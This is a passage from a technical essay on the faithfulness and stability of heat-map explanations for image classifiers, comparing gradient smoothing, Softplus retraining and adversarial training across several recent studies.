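Some real methods come close to this. Mehrpanah and colleagues discuss raising the temperature of a transformer's attention layers, which means dividing the attention scores by a larger constant before the softmax. At a high temperature, every patch of the picture gets almost the same weight. An attacker can barely change such a map, but the map is also uninformative. The swapped ResNet-50, with its R of 0.00 and chance-level accuracy, had a similar problem.

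### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the deployed network uses. Researchers rely on indirect measures of it because they can't check it directly. If they knew what the network used, they wouldn't need the attribution.

One way to measure faithfulness is to compare the attribution with the network's gradient. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), many published measures of faithfulness reduce to this comparison under certain settings. The plain gradient then gets a perfect score by definition, however unstable it is, and smoothing can only make the score worse.

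Another approach is to remove the pixels that the attribution ranks highest and measure how far the network's output or accuracy falls. A large drop suggests that the network was using those pixels.

The two approaches can disagree completely. For example, the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has an output of 1 and a gradient of 0 at x = 2. The zero gradient is perfectly faithful by the first measure, because small changes to x have no effect. It is badly wrong by the second, because removing the feature by setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

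Removal tests have other weaknesses. A picture with holes looks unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange. The result also depends on what fills the holes and on the order in which pixels are removed. Retraining the network on damaged pictures avoids the first problem, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a different network from the one in use. A newer test, ROAD, fills each hole with a noisy estimate based on the surrounding pixels, which makes the damaged pictures look more natural without retraining.

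### Fine detail and the explanation gap

In their 2025 study of complexity and faithfulness, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, Mehrpanah and colleagues break each heat map down into spatial frequencies, much as an audio engineer breaks a sound down into pitches. Slow changes across the picture have low frequencies, while a grainy pattern that flips from one pixel to the next has high ones. They measure complexity by the expected frequency

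EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where ω is the spatial frequency and S(ω) is the heat map's power at that frequency. A lower EF means a smoother map. Before the calculation, they replace the values in each map by their ranks, so overall brightness doesn't matter.

They trace much of the graininess to ReLU. Their proof links how sharply the output responds to pixel values with how sharply the heat map varies across the picture. In the simplified network they analyse, the response has a kink wherever a pixel in the new picture is as bright as the same pixel in a training picture. The gradient therefore jumps at each boundary between areas where the new picture is darker than the training picture and areas where it is brighter. The argument assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar values, which is reasonable for photographs but not for tables of personal records.

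The study also defines an explanation gap. Many explanation methods in effect replace the network f with a smoother surrogate f̃ and show the surrogate's gradient. The gap is

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

taken over the data. The surrogate is usually implicit, so nobody can compute G directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in complexity instead:

ΔEF = |EF(plain gradient) − EF(attribution)|

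The table gives both measures for networks trained on Imagenette, averaged over 1,000 pictures. The units have no meaning of their own.

| Attribution | ReLU, EF | ReLU, ΔEF | Softplus (β = 0.9), EF | Softplus (β = 0.9), ΔEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
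| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |

Training with Softplus nearly halved the complexity of the plain gradient, making it smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network. This left SmoothGrad little to remove, so its gap shrank by a factor of about 20.

The zeros in the first row would appear for any network, because the plain gradient uses no surrogate. The other small values are weak evidence of faithfulness, because ΔEF compares only the overall amount of fine detail in two maps. Shifting a map leaves ΔEF unchanged, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, but a heat map shifted from a dog to the wall behind it attributes the prediction to something else. Two maps with a small ΔEF can therefore still disagree, although a large ΔEF does show that they differ.

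The study tested β from 0.8 to 10 on small convolutional networks. Complexity rose with β on average. The researchers kept accuracy roughly equal by stopping training at a low validation accuracy, which was 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). When they removed this limit on Imagenette and trained for about 200 passes, the networks with smaller β were less accurate, though the paper only plots these accuracies and doesn't tabulate them. The link between β and fine detail was also less clear after the longer training.

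The prediction failed on vision transformers. A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch had an EF of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with the smoother GELU, whose map was therefore slightly grainier.

EF describes variation within one map, whereas R describes how the map changes when the input does, so EF is also not a measure of robustness. A smooth blob that jumps from one corner to another when the input changes has a low EF and a high R, and a grainy pattern that never changes has the reverse. The 2025 study therefore supports the case for Softplus on faithfulness, but it did not test stability under attack. The 2026 comparison tested stability but not faithfulness.

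### Which network does a smoothed map explain?

Averaging a gradient over noisy inputs works as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation. Normal noise with standard deviation τ multiplies a ripple of frequency ω by e^(−τ²ω²/2). Adding the small ripple described earlier to a straight line gives

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(1000x)

The deployed function has a ripple that makes its slope swing between 0 and 2. With τ = 0.003, the filter multiplies the ripple by 0.011, so the averaged slope stays between 0.989 and 1.011. This stable slope is the exact gradient of a surrogate function with almost no ripple, but the deployed function still has the full ripple.

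The plain slope is the better guide to small changes and the averaged slope to large ones. Starting from x = 0, they predict:

| Change in x | True change in output | Predicted by the plain slope | Predicted by the averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 |
| 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.200 | 0.101 |

A claim that smoothing makes an explanation less faithful is incomplete without the size of the change that the explanation should predict.

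When the activation is swapped only to produce heat maps, the maps also explain a surrogate. The 2025 study doesn't report a gap for this swap. SmoothGrad is the most similar method in the table, but the swap's gap could be larger or smaller than SmoothGrad's.

When Softplus is built in before training, the network that makes the predictions is itself smooth, and its plain gradient needs no surrogate. This is the strongest faithfulness argument for retraining, and it holds whatever R turns out to be. In a poster, Mehrpanah and colleagues describe building in Softplus as restricting the set of functions that training searches, "with corresponding accuracy drop", though in practice the restriction depends on the weights staying moderate.

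### Explaining a network or replacing it

Suppose that a scanner prints a small mark on every training scan with a tumour and on no other scan. Let x₁ be 1 if the tumour is visible and x₂ be 1 if the mark is there. A hospital's old network computes f(x) = x₂, and its retrained network computes f(x) = x₁. The gap closes only for the retrained network, although both networks are equally accurate on any scans from that scanner.

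Both networks are linear, so both have an R of 0, and each plain gradient is perfectly faithful to its own network. But an auditor who uses the new network's heat maps to check the old one will conclude that the old network relied on the tumour, when it actually relied on the mark. If G is computed between the two networks, the squared difference at every input is 2, because their gradients have length 1 and are at right angles.

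Training for robustness can change what a network relies on. Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks relied more on shape. Softplus could separately cause such a change, because a network that responds less to fine detail has to rely on other features. The change may be an improvement, but it makes the new heat maps worse evidence about the old network.

Even retraining with the same activation would produce a somewhat different network. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that stronger smoothing made gradient maps more alike across training runs but less faithful to each network's plain gradient. Agreement between the old and new networks' smoothed maps would therefore be weak evidence that the two use the same features. A fairer check would compare plain gradients and include a second ReLU network, trained from new random weights,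 to show how much retraining alone changes them.

Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer methods that act during training because these preserve the integrity of the learned model, whereas changes made afterwards can degrade faithfulness. This is right for someone who is still choosing a network. But retraining doesn't help someone who has to justify last month's diagnoses, because it produces a different network from the one that made them. They can use the original network's plain gradient, which is unstable, or a smoothed version with some measure of how far it departs from the original.

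### Sparsity, stability and faithfulness in one experiment

In a March 2026 study, Bhusal and colleagues measured several qualities of heat maps on the same networks. They kept the original activation function and, for each of three datasets, trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added smoothing block. After the first layer or group of layers, the block blurs each feature map with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps.

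They used four measures, averaged over 1,000 test pictures that all three networks classified correctly:

- The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if every pixel gets the same score and close to 1 if a single pixel gets all of it.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the heat maps before and after adding random noise that leaves the predicted class unchanged.
- Relative output stability (ROS) divides the relative change in the heat map by the change in the logits and takes the worst case nearby. Lower is better.
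- The ROAD score measures faithfulness by how far the network's output falls, on average, as the top-ranked pixels are removed. Higher is better.

The table gives the results for the plain gradient, in the order normal, adversarial, and adversarial with smoothing.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini index | ROS | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9, 79.9, 80.3 | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
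| CIFAR-10 | 90.9, 80.5, 80.8 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| Imagenette | 96.3, 70.8, 66.6 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |

Sparsity, stability under noise and faithfulness mostly improved together. Adversarial training made the maps sparser and raised SSIM on every dataset, and the smoothing block raised SSIM further. The smoothed networks had higher ROAD scores than the normally trained ones in five of six cases. The exception was integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, where the score fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

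Adversarial training made ROS worse, raising it in all six cases, and in the main results the smoothing block reversed only part of the increase each time. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, a second table in the paper gives a ROS of 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would be slightly better than the normal network's 4.25. Bhusal and colleagues describe the block as restoring stability, which is too strong for the Gaussian filter. Mean and median filters did beat normal training on Imagenette, but the paper gives no ROAD scores for them.

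The rise in ROS may be due more to steadier logits than to less stable maps. Suppose a perturbation changes the heat map by 20% in both a normal network and an adversarially trained one, but moves the logits by 2 in the first and by 0.5 in the second. ROS is then 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Adversarial training is meant to keep the output steady, so it can worsen ROS without making the maps less stable. This would also explain why SSIM and ROS moved in opposite directions.

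The ROAD scores are hard to compare between networks for a similar reason. If a network's output falls sharply whichever pixels are missing, its score will be high even with a poor heat map. Removing random pixels from each network's input images as a control would separate the effect of the map's quality from that of the network's fragility. Without that control, and with differences as small as 0.01, the study gives only moderate support to the idea that stability and faithfulness can rise together. Accuracy also fell much more than it usually does with Softplus, by about 10 points on two datasets and nearly 30 on Imagenette.

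Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain-gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much each map made them trust the classification. The average was 2.02 for the normal network, 3.08 for the adversarially trained one and 3.14 with smoothing. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, and 15% chose the normal network's.

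These ratings measure how convincing a map is. The students could not know which pixels the networks used, and several praised the smoothed maps for matching the object. They also put more trust in the classifications of networks that were about 10 percentage points less accurate, which is a reason to be cautious about clean-looking maps.

### When the instability is real

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a robust network has robust explanations without further effort. For other networks, averaging over nearby inputs makes the explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

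On this view, some instability belongs to the network itself, and a faithful explanation should show it. In the two-input network from the first section, only the larger input sets the output, so all the credit switches when the other input becomes larger. An explanation that always gave each input half the credit would be perfectly stable but would hide this switch. Someone checking whether a network is fragile needs to see the switch, and using a smoothed copy for the explanation would hide it while leaving the original network just as fragile.

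The opposite argument is that an explanation can't be a good guide to the output at every nearby input if it changes a lot while the output hardly changes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* turns this into a bound. Infidelity is the error an attribution makes when it predicts how the output responds to a chosen set of changes, and robust infidelity is the worst such error near the input. When the explanation is much more sensitive than the network, the difference between the two sensitivities sets a minimum for the robust infidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* points to a proof that smoothing can increase faithfulness under some assumptions. The ripple example is consistent with both results when the changes are 0.1, but not with either when they are 0.0001.

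*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, because insights that hold across several robust explanations are easier to trust. But a heat map that is the same for every input would pass any robustness test, so agreement between explanations helps only if each one already depends on the network's decision.

Whether smoothing appears to make explanations more faithful can depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests a smoothing method called MeTFA, which slightly lowered faithfulness for some explanation methods on traditional measures and greatly raised it on new "robust" ones. The robust measures partly favor stable explanations by design, since they give higher scores to explanations that stay accurate when the input changes slightly. That requirement suits a doctor who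 wants to know which region of a scan matters, but not a security tester looking for the pixel that changes the diagnosis.

Retraining avoids part of this conflict, because a faithful explanation of a flatter network is also more stable. Smoothing only the heat map leaves the conflict in place, so anyone who does it for a network in use should also show the plain gradient. That takes one extra backward pass, and a large difference between the two maps is a sign that the stable one leaves something out.
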